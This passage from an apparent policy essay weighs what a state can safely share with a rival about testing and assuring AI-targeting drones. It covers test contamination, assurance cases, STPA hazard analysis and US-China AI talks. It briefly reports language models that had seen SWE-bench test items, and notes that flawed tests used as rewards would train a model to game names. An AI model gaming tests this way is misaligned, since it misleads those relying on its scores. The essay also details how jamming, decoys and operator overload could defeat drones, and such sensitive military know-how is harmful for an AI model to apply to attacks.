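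This weakens the case for giving the rival a set large enough for testing but too small for training. Testing needs far fewer examples than training, which takes thousands. If a drone makes no mistakes on 149 trucks chosen at random, its makers can be 95 per cent confident that it misidentifies fewer than 2 in 100. But 149 measured images of the giver's tanks would let the rival correct its simulator and then generate as many training images as it liked. Giving the rival 149 images of trucks instead would be much safer.

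### When developers train on the test

Language models show what happens to tests that developers can obtain. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real faults in public software. A model receives the faulty program and a description of the fault, and must write a repair, which hidden tests then check.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped publishing its scores on the benchmark in February 2026, partly because test items had got into models' training data (contamination). OpenAI first noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. One required a setting that the problem description never named, but in its written reasoning the model recalled roughly which later version of the software had introduced it.

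OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem. All three reproduced the original repair or exact wording from the description for some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given only its identification number. This shows that the models had seen some of the test. OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but the questioning did not measure how much this raised their scores.

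The companies may not have intended any of this, since the problems came from public code that many developers train on. But a rival that received several thousand labelled pictures of tanks would train on them deliberately. OpenAI recommends password-protecting published tests and marking them with canary strings, which are unique sequences of characters that let developers find the files and exclude them from training. Canary strings work only if the developer wants to exclude the test. The rival's engineers could easily delete them, and whoever supplied the pictures could not query the rival's drone to find out whether they had.

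Training on the test also makes it useless for checking safety. Suppose the drone misidentifies 6 trucks in 100, and the rival trains it on the giver's test pictures until it gets them all right. It may still misidentify 5 in 100 trucks on the road. If the ministry relies on the test, it will send the drone out believing the fault is fixed. A rival that wanted to prevent accidents would keep some of the pictures for testing and never train on them.

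Programming benchmarks are also easy to convert into training environments. A developer lets a model attempt a repair, runs the hidden tests and rewards the model if the repair passes. The developer can also make new problems by applying the original procedure to other public software. After giving up on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI later reported that the best score on the new benchmark's public part had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. Better models may account for most of that, but the rise suggests that even a new public test may not stay difficult for long.

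But a flawed test makes a poor training environment. OpenAI examined 138 problems that an earlier model had often failed to solve and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Some tests rejected correct repairs because a function did not have a particular name, so a developer that used these tests as rewards would train its model to guess names.

A radar simulator can produce both test and training images without being converted. In 2026, Camus and colleagues used the same simulator to produce their training images and nine extra sets of test images, changing little more than the viewing angles and the ground. If the giver supplied such a simulator only for testing, the giver would have no practical way to prevent the rival from using it for training.

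### Hidden test items

The side with the test images could keep them, run the rival's model on them, and give the rival only a score. This can work between partners. In 2025, Camus and colleagues repeated their experiment on measured images that the team training the models never saw. The images showed other vehicles and came from another radar, and the results were similar.

When rivals test a drone's model, one side has to give up control of either the model or the test pictures. If the rival sends its model, the giver of the pictures can copy it and search it for weaknesses that a decoy could exploit. If the giver sends its pictures to the rival's computers, the rival can save them. Flying the drone over a test range doesn't help, because its camera records the targets. Bucknall and colleagues report early demonstrations of secure environments that keep test data private, but also warn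 that joint testing may expose the models and the testing systems to tampering. The rival might also submit a different model from the one in its drones.

Even if both sides solved this problem, the scores would leak information about the hidden pictures. The radar experiments of 2026 provide a good illustration. The researchers trained models on 11 versions of the same simulated images, which differed only in how radar waves bounced between the vehicle and the ground, and tested each version on MSTAR:

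| Simulated ground | Right on measured images (%) |
|---|---|
| No reflections between vehicle and ground | 77.9 |
| Perfectly flat | 79.4 |
| Gently undulating | 82.3 |
| Smooth, like tarmac | 84.5 |
| Moderately rough bare soil | 86.4 |

The other six kinds of ground scored between 83.4 and 85.9. A rival that received these 11 scores would know which ground to simulate without ever seeing a measured image. If it had been simulating flat ground, switching would raise its score by 7 points. It could then adjust the armour's reflectivity in the same way, followed by the shape of the turret. With each score, it could make its simulated tank a little more like the real tank of whoever supplied the scores.

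The tester can limit the leak by reporting less detail. A score out of 1,000 has 1,001 possible values, so it carries at most about 10 bits of information, as much as ten yes-or-no answers. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit. The tester can also limit the number of attempts and replace the images regularly. But replacing measured images is expensive, and a rival that learns only that its drone failed doesn't know what to repair.

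Hiding the items may also achieve less than the giver expects. Models trained on nine kinds of rough ground at once averaged 86.5 per cent, as good as models trained on the best single kind. A rival with a fast simulator could train this way without any scores from the giver.

Repeated testing can also mislead the rival about its own drone. Suppose its engineers submit 20 versions to a hidden test of 400 pictures, and each version correctly identifies 80 per cent of vehicles in general. Chance moves each score by about 2 points. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the best will score about 84 per cent, and a ministry that looks only at that score will think the drone has improved.

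### Civilian pictures and recipes

Sharing only pictures of civilian objects would suit a neighbour that worries about burnt trucks. The rival could test its drone on pictures of trucks, buses and ambulances in smoke without learning anything directly about what the neighbour's tanks look like. The rival could collect most of the ordinary camera pictures itself, so sharing those would mainly save it time. Radar and infrared images of civilian vehicles are probably harder to get.

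However, a model that recognises trucks better is also better at telling them from tanks. The rival could use that improvement to detect more tanks by loosening the drone's threshold, even though the giver shared no pictures of tanks.

Civilian pictures from a single place can also mislead the model. Camus and colleagues warned in 2022 that radar models may learn to recognise the ground around a vehicle instead of the vehicle. If the giver's pictures showed trucks only on dry grass and the rival's tank pictures all showed mud, the drone might learn to treat any vehicle on mud as a tank. It could pass every test on the giver's pictures and then attack trucks once rain made the ground muddy.

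The giver could instead explain how to build a test set and leave the rival to collect the pictures. The instructions might cover how many trucks to include, which weather conditions and angles to vary, how to check the labels, and how to keep test pictures out of training. Much of this is already in published papers, so it would add little to what a strong rival knows. A weak rival might learn more but be unable to afford to build the test set.

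The recipe has the same drawback as the simulator, because a team that can use it to build a good test set can also use it to build a good training set. But the rival can't apply it equally well to every vehicle. It can hire civilian trucks, burn straw beside them and photograph them from every side, but it can't do that with the giver's newest tank unless it captures one.

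## What test plans and assurance cases reveal about how a force will fight

A test plan or an assurance case for a real weapon has to state what the weapon is for and where it is expected to work. A rival's analysts could use either document to work out how the giver means to fight, even if it contained no training images. Instructions for building a test set, by contrast, need not mention the giver's own weapons.

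### How an assurance case is built

An assurance case has four parts:

- a top claim, which states that the system is acceptable for some use
- an argument, which divides the top claim into smaller claims that would together establish it
- evidence for each smaller claim, such as test results
- the conditions of use, which say where, when and against what the top claim holds.

Suppose the giver's army writes a case for its own drone. The top claim is that the drone is acceptable for attacking armoured vehicles at 2–5 km in temperate terrain, with an operator able to cancel within 8 seconds. When the drone marks a vehicle, it sends the operator a picture, and it fires 8 seconds later unless he cancels. The army divides the top claim into three smaller ones:

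| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The drone rarely mistakes civilian trucks for armoured vehicles | It mistook 4 of 500 trucks |
| An operator who sees a wrong target can cancel in time | Operators cancelled 47 of 50 mistakes that testers had planted |
| The drone holds fire if the radio link fails | It held fire in all 299 trials in which testers cut the link |

If the drone marks 4 trucks in 500 and operators miss 3 mistakes in 50, it will attack about one truck in 2,000. Because the army has written out its argument, a critic can challenge a particular step, for example by objecting that planted mistakes are easier to spot than real ones, or that the operators knew they were in a trial. Kapusta and colleagues propose a claims-based framework of this general kind for the Pentagon.

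The test conditions matter as much as the results. The army has not shown how the drone performs in a desert or at 6 km, so a commander who wanted to use it there would need new evidence.

### What a test plan adds

Testers write the test plan before they have results. It lists the environments, opposing forces and ranges they will use, the pass marks, and the operator's role. If the plan includes the acceptable failure rates that Apollo Research wants agencies to set in advance, anyone who obtains it will learn how much error the agency tolerates.

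The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing also requires testers to identify conditions that could push a system outside its expected limits, and to state when and how often its developers retrain the model. They also need a strategy for evaluating the operator and the machine together.

Some of the test data must stay hidden from the developers. The manual requires these data to represent real operations and to use existing scenarios, such as defence planning scenarios, which describe the wars a government is preparing for. *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025) reports that the Pentagon's guidebook on earlier testing also covers the concept of employment, meaning how a force intends to use a system. Because a good test resembles the war an army expects, a more realistic test plan reveals more about how that army will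 fight.

### What an analyst could infer

Suppose the giver has a temperate northern border with the rival and a desert border with another country to the south. The words "temperate terrain" then suggest that the army built the drone for the northern theatre. Armed forces choose different equipment for different regions. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that two Pentagon officials wrote in an October 2026 letter that commanders in the Pacific and Europe may need different combinations of autonomous systems.

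**Tactics.** A drone that can fire from 5 km can stay out of reach of anti-aircraft guns with a range of 4 km. If a rival protects its tank columns with such guns and learns the drone's firing range, it will know that it needs something with a longer reach.

**Communications.** The drone has to send a picture before every attack, so the rival can listen for the transmission as a warning. The claim about link failure is more damaging because, if the drone holds fire whenever the link fails, the rival can stop it by jamming the radio, without having to fool the image model.

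**Tolerance of error.** The test results suggest that the army accepts misidentifying about 1 truck in 100. If the plan also sets a looser limit for major combat, the rival learns how far the army would relax its standards in war. British policy suggests that AI replacing an existing method should perform at least as well overall. Under such a standard, an analyst who knows the drone's pass mark could estimate how often human crews make the same mistake.

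**The end of human control.** Eight seconds after the drone marks a vehicle, nobody can stop the attack. A tank moving at 54 km/h covers 120 metres in that time, so a crew that detects the transmission may be able to reach cover. If the test plan has four operators supervising 12 drones, the rival can also try to overload them. If three of one operator's drones marked decoys at once, the operator would have less than 3 seconds for each picture.

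The analyst could be wrong about much of this. The conditions in an assurance case show what the army has evidence the drone can do, and the drone may be able to do more. The army may have tested in temperate terrain simply because its test range is there.

### Gaps and combinations

An analyst can learn from what a document leaves out. Suppose the giver blacks out the permitted failure rate for the link test, but leaves in the requirement for 299 trials without a failure and a confidence level of 95 per cent. If *f* is the failure rate the army wants to rule out, the analyst can solve:

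(1 − *f*)²⁹⁹ = 0.05

The answer is about 1 per cent, which is the figure under the black ink.

Omissions from public guidance can also be revealing. The American manual excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. A foreign reader can conclude that in December 2024 the Pentagon did not yet trust its methods for operational testing of these systems, including the language models that armies want for staff work.

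The Pentagon restricted its old test reports because enemies could combine scattered facts from them, and an analyst can do the same with documents about the drone. Suppose he starts out thinking that the drone is equally likely to be for the northern border or the southern one. He can update this guess with each document he finds:

new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the document is if the drone is for the north

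The assurance case mentions temperate terrain. He considers that mention three times as likely if the drone is meant for the north as if it isn't. He then finds a contract for cold-weather batteries and a notice closing a northern airfield for drone trials, and gives each the same weight as the mention of terrain.

| Documents read | Odds that the drone is for the north | Probability |
|---|---|---|
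| None | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Assurance case | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Case and battery contract | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Case, contract and airfield notice | 27 to 1 | 96% |

The calculation assumes that the documents are independent clues. If the army's only test range is in the north, that one fact could explain all three, and the analyst should be much less confident. The giver is still at risk, because an official who checks each document separately would probably release them all. Before giving an assurance case to a rival, the giver should compare it with what the rival can already read.

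### What governments already publish

Britain publishes its requirements for military AI, but not the answers that project teams give for particular weapons. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) tells teams to define the conditions in which a system will operate and to set limits on it, such as limits of place, time or function. They must set performance targets and show that the system meets them, with more confidence where failure would be more serious. For every agreed use, they must also state where humans are involved and who is responsible. In the drone's case, the answers to these requirements would help an enemy most.

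The ministry has withheld some of the policy. It replaced references to internal documents with "extant internal policy". *Supporting Resources*, a page for a discussion tool developed with the ministry's research laboratory, states that Part 2, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, is not currently available to the public. But the Defence AI Centre has published a handbook for practitioners that builds on JSP 936, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The cover note to the public part calls the policy in many ways an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. The ministry has promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review is due by November 2026.

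The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, is the American policy on autonomous weapons and sets guidelines for making their failures less likely and less harmful. Breaking Defense reports that the 2023 revision grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart of the decisions officials must make before a programme can go ahead. The original version, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes, listed jamming and decoys among the possible causes of failure. A rival can learn from that list that the Pentagon worries about decoys, but not which decoys work.

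The directive may already have changed again. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending.

### Four forms of disclosure

A giver that wants to teach a rival how to write an assurance case has four main options.

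| What the giver shares | What the receiver learns about assurance | What the receiver learns about the giver |
|---|---|---|
| Blank template | Which questions to answer, but not what a good answer looks like | Which dangers its officials think about |
| Worked civilian example | How to divide a claim and how much evidence each part needs | Its standards of evidence, but almost nothing about its weapons |
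| Redacted military case | How to argue about a real weapon, with important steps missing | Whatever the remaining numbers, headings and gaps imply |
| Full military case | A complete military argument with its evidence | Intended theatre, ranges, communications, tolerance of error and known weaknesses |

Sharing a blank template carries little risk, but much of it would repeat public guidance. It may also do little to help a rival with poor testers, who could fill in every box with weak evidence and believe they had made their drone safe.

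A worked civilian example would help them more. The giver could write a full case for a drone that searches for lost walkers on open hillsides in daylight, with a rescuer checking every picture. The receiver would see how the giver chose the number of trials, responded to failed tests, and ruled out untested uses. However, nobody would be jamming the drone or trying to fool it. JSP 936 requires British teams that buy a civilian robotic or autonomous system to work out how military conditions differ from those it was designed for, and to test the AI for any loss of performance. The rival's engineers would have to do this work themselves.

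Redaction works badly for assurance cases because the conditions of use reveal the most about the giver and are also essential to the argument. If the range, terrain and time limit were blacked out, the drone's top claim would be only that the drone is acceptable for attacking armoured vehicles, which would teach the rival's testers to make claims without stating their conditions. The giver would do better to invent a weapon and write a complete case for it, including jamming and decoys, using no numbers from its own systems.

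Sharing a full assurance case makes sense mainly between allies, who may have to fight beside each other's drones. A rival can learn most of the same lessons from a civilian example or an invented weapon, which would reveal far less about how the force will fight.

### When disclosure reassures

Keeping all of this secret is also risky. If the rival believes that the giver's drones choose and attack targets with nobody watching, it may shoot at any drone that comes near the border, or decide in a crisis that it has to strike first. The giver could reduce this fear by explaining where a human must approve an attack, though this would reveal some of its doctrine.

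Assurances about human control can reassure a rival only if the rival believes them. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story from June 2026, describes an American targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April and did not release, although it is unclassified. The doctrine refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told the reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements may be compatible, since the official may have been describing current practice, but a suspicious government would probably give more weight to the unreleased doctrine.

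Whether a force follows its own assurance principles also matters. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a Government Accountability Office survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage. But the principles come from a memo rather than a binding instruction, and a rival that read the survey would have some reason to discount American assurances based on them.

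Vague language can also reduce trust. Just Security says people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". The giver could truthfully call its drone operator-supervised even though it fires if the operator does nothing for 8 seconds. The rival might take the term to mean that a person approves every attack. If it later learned how the drone works, it would trust the giver less than if it had been told nothing.

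A promise of human approval has another drawback. If a state has told its rival that a person approves every attack, and one of its drones then destroys a border truck by mistake, the rival will find it harder to believe that the attack was an accident.

Disclosure is still worth the loss when the rival's fear of the drones is a likely cause of war, when the rival can check the rule against what the drones do, and when knowing the rule would not help it defeat them. A general rule usually provides most of the reassurance. For example, a state could disclose that a person must approve every attack within 20 km of the border in peacetime, but keep the number of operators and the 8 seconds secret. Disclosing this rule would also do the state little harm in war, because the rule would no longer apply.

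It is harder to decide whether to disclose the link rule, under which a drone holds fire when it loses contact with its operator. Disclosing it would reassure the rival, because the rule makes an attack by a stray drone less likely. But if the drone follows the same rule in war, the rival also learns that jamming will keep it from firing. The disclosing side should share the rule only if it applies just in peacetime, or if the rival is likely to try jamming anyway and would soon discover the effect.

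## Sharing the process: hazard analysis, safety management and documentation

A state that doesn't want to describe its own weapons can still teach a rival how to organise safety work. The teaching would cover six tasks:

- finding the ways in which a system could cause harm
- ranking them, so that the worst get attention first
- making a named person responsible for each one
- deciding who may stop a deployment
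- recording every change to the system and the tests that followed it
- reporting incidents and investigating them.

The giver can teach hazard analysis, safety management and documentation without sharing images of military targets such as tanks. For example, a change record might show that testers approved version 12 of a drone's model, while the drones at the border now run version 14, which nobody has tested. The giver only has to explain why such a record is worth keeping.

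### A hazard analysis without weapon data

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is one published method of hazard analysis. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put a free handbook for it online in 2018. Engineers use STPA to look for failures of control as well as broken parts. This suits drones, because a drone can attack a truck by mistake even when every component is working as designed.

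Suppose the giver's instructors teach the method with an invented drone. It fires 20 seconds after marking a vehicle unless its operator orders it to hold fire. The class works through four steps:

1. They name the losses they want to prevent, such as dead civilians or an unintended war, and the hazards that could lead to them. One hazard is that the drone fires at a civilian vehicle.
2. They draw a diagram of who controls what. Headquarters assigns the operator an area, the operator can order the drone to hold fire, and the drone's software controls the missile. The diagram also shows what each of them knows. The operator, for instance, sees one picture and a confidence figure.
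3. They take each command in turn and ask how it could be unsafe.
4. They work out what could cause each unsafe command and write requirements to prevent it.

STPA has four standard questions for the third step. Applied to the order to hold fire, they might give these answers:

| Question | Example |
|---|---|
| Could it be dangerous not to give the order? | The drone has marked a truck, and the operator does nothing |
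| Could it be dangerous to give it? | The drone has marked a tank that is about to fire on the operator's own troops |
| Could it come too early, too late or in the wrong order? | The operator gives it after the missile has left |
| Could it end too soon or last too long? | The order lapses when the radio link restarts, and the drone attacks a truck it marked earlier |

In the fourth step, the class might find that the operator does nothing because three pictures arrived at once, or because the picture on his screen is ten seconds old. They could then require the drone to show the age of each picture and to send only one at a time. They might also find that restarting the link clears the order to hold fire but not the list of marked vehicles. They could fix this with a few lines of conventional software that clear the list too.

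The instructors have taught all this without revealing a range, an error rate or a picture from their own drones. The rival's engineers can repeat the analysis on their real drone at home without showing anyone the result.

The method does have some military use. The second answer in the table describes a tank that gets away, and engineers following the handbook can count a failed mission as a loss. An army could therefore use STPA to find why its drones don't attack when they should. This would improve how its crews operate the drones, though it wouldn't help the model recognise a tank.

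### Ranking a hazard and accepting the risk

The instructors could rank hazards using MIL-STD-882E, the American military's public standard for system safety. It rates each risk as high, serious, medium or low by combining four levels of severity with a scale of probability. A hazard that could kill someone has the highest severity level, "catastrophic".

Suppose the rival's drone mistakes 6 trucks in 100 for tanks, operators stop nine in ten of the resulting attacks, and each drone meets 50 trucks in its service life. The chance that a given drone attacks at least one truck is:

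1 − 0.994⁵⁰ ≈ 26 per cent

This is a high risk. If a stricter threshold cuts the mistakes to 1 in 100 and operators stop 19 in 20 attacks, the chance falls to about 2.5 per cent. By the standard's example figures, the risk is still high, and it drops to "serious" only when the chance falls below 1 in 1,000.

Under Pentagon rules, a programme manager may accept a medium or low risk, but only a senior acquisition official may accept a high one. It is easy to teach the principle that whoever has to deliver the drone on time should not decide whether it is safe enough. The standard also ranks remedies, with design changes at the top and warnings and training at the bottom, so a ministry that responds to burnt trucks by telling its operators to be more careful is using the weakest kind.

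The calculation relies on the figure of 6 in 100, which may not hold on roads or in weather that the testers never tried. The rival learns from process guidance that it needs this figure, but still has to measure it.

### Two arguments for starting with process

The most systematic comparison comes from Bucknall and colleagues, who assess four areas of cooperation on civilian AI safety against four risks.

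| Area | Advances AI in general | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Gives an opening for sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying claims about a system | Unlikely, unless the method uncovers unknown properties | Avoidable if the claims cover only what all parties know | Inspectors may see hardware and security measures | A hidden flaw could let a state feign compliance |
| Protocols | Little risk on established topics | Minimal where knowledge is already shared | Little risk unless the protocols are very specific | No contact with AI systems, but states may bend standards to suit themselves |
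| Shared infrastructure | Possible, because the tools have many uses | Possible, but partners can watch for it on a shared system | Possible if it builds on national infrastructure | Misuse of computing power, or tampering |
| Evaluations | Unlikely directly | Techniques for getting the best out of a model may transfer | Depends on the subject; cyberattack is sensitive | Joint tests may give access to models and test systems |

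They judge the first two areas less difficult for rivals than the last two. Protocols are less difficult because writing down shared knowledge transfers little. One of their examples is a standard for incident reports, which would define an AI incident and specify how serious one must be to be reported, what the report must contain, and who receives it.

RAND prefers talks with China on risk management and incident reporting partly because they would generally not reveal the most sensitive technical details. It also expects the United States to learn from them. When RAND wrote in January 2025, all three of China's existing AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still discussing how such a scheme might work. Talks are easier to defend domestically when both sides learn from them than when one side only gives knowledge away.

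### What a familiar procedure can change

It is hard to see how a protocol that contains only common knowledge makes anyone safer. Bucknall and colleagues don't answer this, because they assess the risks of cooperation and leave its specific benefits to later research. A protocol with no useful content would therefore also do well in their table.

The best reply is that people often know a procedure without following it. The Pentagon wrote its own principles for responsible AI, yet officials on four of ten projects told auditors that their projects' requirements did not align with those principles. Likewise, the rival's engineers may know that a retrained model needs new tests, but their ministry may never ask for them. If talks with the giver led the ministry to demand those tests, the talks would prevent accidents without teaching the engineers anything.

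The benefit therefore depends on whether the talks change what the ministry does. If the ministry would have adopted the rule that year anyway, or will never adopt it, the giver has achieved nothing. A foreign example is most likely to matter when somebody inside the ministry already wants the rule and needs an argument for it.

Documents also don't teach the skill of using them. An analyst who has studied many accidents will think of the order that lapses when the radio restarts, while a beginner with the same handbook may write only that "the operator could make a mistake". So the giver would have to teach through joint exercises, where the rival could see how experienced engineers diagnose a failure, which was also a danger in the rocket reviews. Instructors can reduce this danger by working only on invented systems and refusing to discuss the rival's real failures. But once the rival's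 engineers have learned to question their own assumptions, they will do so on every weapon they build, including those the giver would rather see fail. That is probably the rival's largest military gain from shared process, apart from the chance that an orderly approval system also gets weapons into service sooner.

A state may also adopt only the paperwork. Its engineers could fill in the STPA tables after the drone is finished, and its officials could sign off on every risk they are shown. This may be worse than having no process, because a complete file may make a minister confident enough to send the drone to a busier road.

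Outsiders can look for signs of this by asking whether the ministry has ever stopped a deployment and by counting its incident reports. Suppose the rival flies 10,000 missions a year and similar drones elsewhere attack the wrong vehicle about once in 1,000 missions. The rival should expect about 10 such attacks a year. If it reports none, chance is a very poor explanation, because the probability of no attacks at that rate is about *e*⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 22,000. Either its drones make this mistake far less often than similar drones do, or its units aren't reporting. However, this check requires the rival to share its totals, and it could invent a plausible number.

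### The record of civil aviation

Civil aviation is a partial test of these arguments, because China's airlines became much safer while foreigners were helping them. In June 1994 a China Northwest airliner broke up soon after leaving Xi'an, killing all 160 people on board. Maintenance staff had connected two channels of the autopilot the wrong way round. An independent check of their work, which requires no secret technology, would probably have revealed the mistake.

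American regulators, Boeing and other foreign companies trained Chinese officials, pilots and airline managers over many years. In 2004 the United States and China set up an Aviation Cooperation Program that brought government agencies and companies together for this training. China also takes part in the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency whose standards cover accident investigation and safety management. After a crash at Yichun killed 44 people in August 2010, no Chinese airline had another fatal crash until March 2022, even as traffic grew enormously. The 2022 crash was of a China Eastern Boeing 737 with 132 people on board.

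It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from shared process. Chinese airlines also replaced Soviet aircraft with newer Western ones, and their regulator had unusual power over them. But new aircraft can't be the whole explanation, because a China Southern airliner that crashed near Guilin in 1992, killing 141 people, was a modern Boeing 737. Training, inspection and discipline probably made a large difference, although the record doesn't show how much of that work China would have managed alone.

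The best-known military diversion from this cooperation involved equipment. In the 1990s China bought American machine tools to make parts for civil airliners, and some of the tools ended up at a factory that built military aircraft and missiles. Safety training may also have helped the Chinese air force, since military mechanics can learn to check each other's work as easily as civilian ones, but nobody seems to have shown that it did or measured the effect.

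Aviation was also an easier case than military drones would be. China had strong reasons to go beyond paperwork, because an airline loses passengers when its aircraft crash and foreign regulators can refuse to let it land. Airliner crashes are also hard to hide, whereas an army can keep quiet about a burnt truck on its own side of the border. Military drones may also face interference from an opponent, which a regulator can't order to stop. China's success with airlines shows that a state can adopt foreign safety practices thoroughly, but it is weak evidence that an army would.

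### Practices that Chinese and American experts accepted

American, Chinese, Indian and European experts have already written down some common practices for military AI in a white paper, which CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises. They wrote it over nearly two years in a track 2 dialogue (unofficial talks among academics, former officials and other specialists).

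Several of the paper's 22 practices concern process. Before an army moves an AI system to a new setting, it should identify, analyse and deal with the hazards there. Test plans should list the catastrophic errors that could occur and how to prevent or detect them. Governments should consider common standards for investigating serious incidents, and should publish parts of their testing process. Until they have more experience, they should proceed cautiously.

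On the border road, the first of these would require a new analysis before a drone tested in the desert flies over forest and farm traffic. A ministry that followed this rule could avoid a serious accident, and its engineers would learn nothing about vision models from reading it, and little about how to do the analysis. For example, the list calls for test data from conditions as close as possible to real operations, but the summary doesn't specify how many trucks to photograph or in what weather.

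Much of the list resembles public American guidance, as one would expect of a codification. It adds evidence that Chinese specialists can accept such practices in a text about weapons. However, those specialists did not bind their government, and states are asked only to consider which practices might become part of a formal agreement.

### The dialogue since September 2026

When American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side treated runaway AI as a theoretical worry and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that China naturally sees American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap". This suspicion is another argument for beginning with process, since sharing it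 requires neither side to give up a weapon.

The two governments tried again in September 2026. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency Xinhua, announced that they would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and open a channel for AI-related incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue.

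Incident reporting is high on the agenda for the next round of China-US AI talks. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, described the plans in *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The two sides would first discuss how to classify AI risks, including what counts as a major one. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if a government fails to report.

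Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, added testing to the list in a speech in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. So both governments have chosen roughly the topics that RAND recommended, and testing practice is a step towards more technical ones.

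An incident channel needs many supporting procedures. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo says the US and Chinese governments would each first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on a threshold for alerting each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. He thinks an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would be a likely trigger. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported in mid-November that neither the staffing nor the response to an alert was public.

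It is unclear whether a mistaken drone attack would count. The examples that officials and analysts give mostly concern civilian models. The dialogue also grew out of trade talks, and trade officials are poorly placed to discuss how an army tests its weapons. China's commerce ministry said in September that the first round had taken place under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026).

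Military AI came up when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes further than the understanding of November 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Xinhua reported that Xi had said the two countries should keep AI under human control, an account repeated in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

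TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two governments would have to decide what counts as a major operation. One drone firing at one truck probably doesn't, although it could start a war. They would also have to decide whether an operator who has 20 seconds to cancel an attack is involved enough.

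The two militaries hold their own talks on crises and dangerous encounters. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) lists a meeting on crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November and another on unsafe encounters in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. It also cites a South China Morning Post report from November that the two militaries were working to finalise a memorandum on preventing accidents, but that progress had been slow amid differing views within the American administration. Officers who already discuss near-collisions would be better placed than trade officials to agree on how to report a drone's mistaken attack, but the two governments have not announced that they will give them that task.

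*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, reported that China and the United States had confirmed the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November. It is unclear whether the meeting went ahead that day. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, Gilad Abiri proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

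## Whether safer weapons are used more boldly

If better procedures make the rival's drones less likely to attack trucks by mistake, its commanders will have less reason to keep the drones on the ground. This would be a case of risk compensation, in which people who feel safer take more risk. The extra risk can offset some or all of a safety measure's benefit, or even exceed it. Most of the evidence for risk compensation comes from road safety.

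### Seat belts and reckless driving

In the 1960s the American government required carmakers to fit seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes and other safety features (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, tried to estimate how many people would have died without these rules. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalls that his research assistant could find no benefit. The rules seemed to have made accidents less harmful but more frequent, so about as many drivers died as before. The abstract of Peltzman (1975), *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, more cautiously describes the evidence as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

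Making drivers safer may also have endangered other people. According to *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977), Peltzman concluded that more deaths outside the cars offset the lives saved inside them. Truck drivers on the border road are in the same position as the pedestrians and cyclists, because they would bear the risk of bolder flying without benefiting from it.

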